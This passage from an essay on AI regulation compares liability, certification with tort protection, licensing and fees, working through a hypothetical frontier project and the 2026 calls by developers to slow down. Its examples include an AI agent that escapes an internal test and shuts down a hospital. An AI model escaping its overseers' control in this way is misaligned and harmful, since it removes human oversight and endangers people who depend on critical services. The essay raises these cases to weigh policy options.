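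Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess the risk. Only that department could bring a case, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order a halt. Truthout objects that the developers might pay the evaluators' salaries.

The requirement that the risk be imminent may matter more than the number of deaths. The 1% version of the invented project has an expected harm of $100 billion, far above the bill's financial threshold. But the government might struggle to convince a judge that a disaster with a 1% chance of happening was imminent. The bill seems better suited to emergencies, such as an agent that has already escaped, than to deciding which models are worth their risk. A licence would be stricter because the developer would have to make its case before release.

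### Protection in exchange for certification

Ball proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over what customers do with their models. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a similar exchange.

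In the earlier hypothetical cases, the protection could cover the developer whose customer used its model to make a pathogen, but it would not cover the developer whose agent escaped from an internal test and shut down a hospital, because no customer misused that agent.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that it can be worth setting safety standards in advance and letting companies that meet them pay lower damages, or none. Courts make mistakes, so companies face unpredictable lawsuits and may avoid activities that would benefit society more than themselves.

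The 1% version of the invented project fits this theory. If nothing safer exists, the full charge stops a release that would be worth $90 billion to society, whereas a certified developer with complete protection would go ahead and earn $50 billion. But if the $40 billion method exists and the certifier requires only the $10 billion one, society misses out on the additional $60 billion that the safest version would provide. If the certifier approves the 5% version, society loses $300 billion on average.

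The scheme therefore depends on the standard. Ball wants certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody knows yet which approach works best. But they could also compete by asking less of developers. Ball includes safeguards against this, and exempting developers from only part of their liability would leave them some incentive to exceed the standard.

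### Which objections also apply to prices?

The criticism that **regulators know too little** to set good limits applies equally to a fee that a public agency sets. Weitzman argues that finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity. Strict liability requires less information because a court can wait and measure the actual harm, but that advantage disappears for harms that no court could measure or collect damages for. The punitive damages Weil proposes would also require an estimate of those risks, and he points out that any programme for reducing AI risk relies on one, at least implicitly.

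Another objection is that **AI work would move abroad**. In *The limits of liability*, Weil expects this to be a problem for both strong liability and regulation. People injured in a country with strict rules could still sue a foreign developer, but they might collect nothing unless it had substantial assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

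How much this matters depends on how likely companies are to leave. Suppose a strict rule requiring the 0.1% version might drive the hypothetical project to a country where the developer would release the 5% version. Under a weaker rule, the developer would stay and release the 1% version. The strict rule is worth $150 billion if the developer stays but costs $300 billion if it leaves. The weaker rule is worth $90 billion for certain. The strict rule is therefore better only if the chance that the developer leaves is below about 13%. The same calculation applies to a charge that would lead the developer to choose the 0.1% version.

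Countries acting separately may also choose a fee when a cap would be better for the world as a whole. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that, under certain conditions, each jurisdiction should still choose between them using the original formula, with its own costs and benefits. A country that would suffer only a small part of a global disaster sees less benefit in preventing it, so its calculation might favor a fee.

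In response to the worry that China would race ahead, Common Dreams calls for an international agreement with inspections, like the one on nuclear weapons. The US government currently seems unlikely to negotiate such an agreement. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said of AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

**Limits can also sacrifice benefits.** Common Dreams argues that licensing made the nuclear industry safer without destroying it, while Weil says that regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power. Both can be partly right. Existing reactors kept running, and Weil agrees that nuclear power is much safer than coal or gas. But if strict rules led countries to burn more coal instead, those rules may have caused deaths. A charge can also stop a worthwhile project, as it does with the 1% version, but unlike a ban, it lets a developer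 that expects very large gains pay and go ahead.

Finally, **a government may keep a ban after the danger has passed**, as critics of the pauses in virus research feared. A charge based on actual harm avoids this problem because safer companies automatically pay less. But a fee or bond can become outdated as easily as a ban. The US government left its minimum bonds for oil and gas wells unchanged for more than half a century. A law could reduce the risk of an outdated ban by stating what developers must demonstrate for the ban to end, or by making it expire unless the legislature renews it.

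### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, leading AI developers asked for a slower pace. According to Pringle, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to slow down and suggested that the US government would have to help coordinate safety standards worldwide and make them legally binding. Sam Altman similarly told Fortune that it would be "insane" for companies and governments not to change how they handle the technology. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at no more than 10%.

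The administration refused, and Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Truthout reports that he has also called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

As Bessent replied, each company can slow down whenever it likes, but that doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma Jones described. A limit that binds all the companies could solve it. They also have a commercial interest in how such a limit works, because strict rules can keep out new competitors, so their support for a limit doesn't prove that it is well designed.

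Bessent also defended the refusal to shield AI companies from liability. He asked people to imagine a company warning of a 10% chance of "an extinction-level event" and then asking the government to take away its liability. Keeping companies liable preserves an incentive to prevent smaller disasters, but it does little to deter them from risking extinction.
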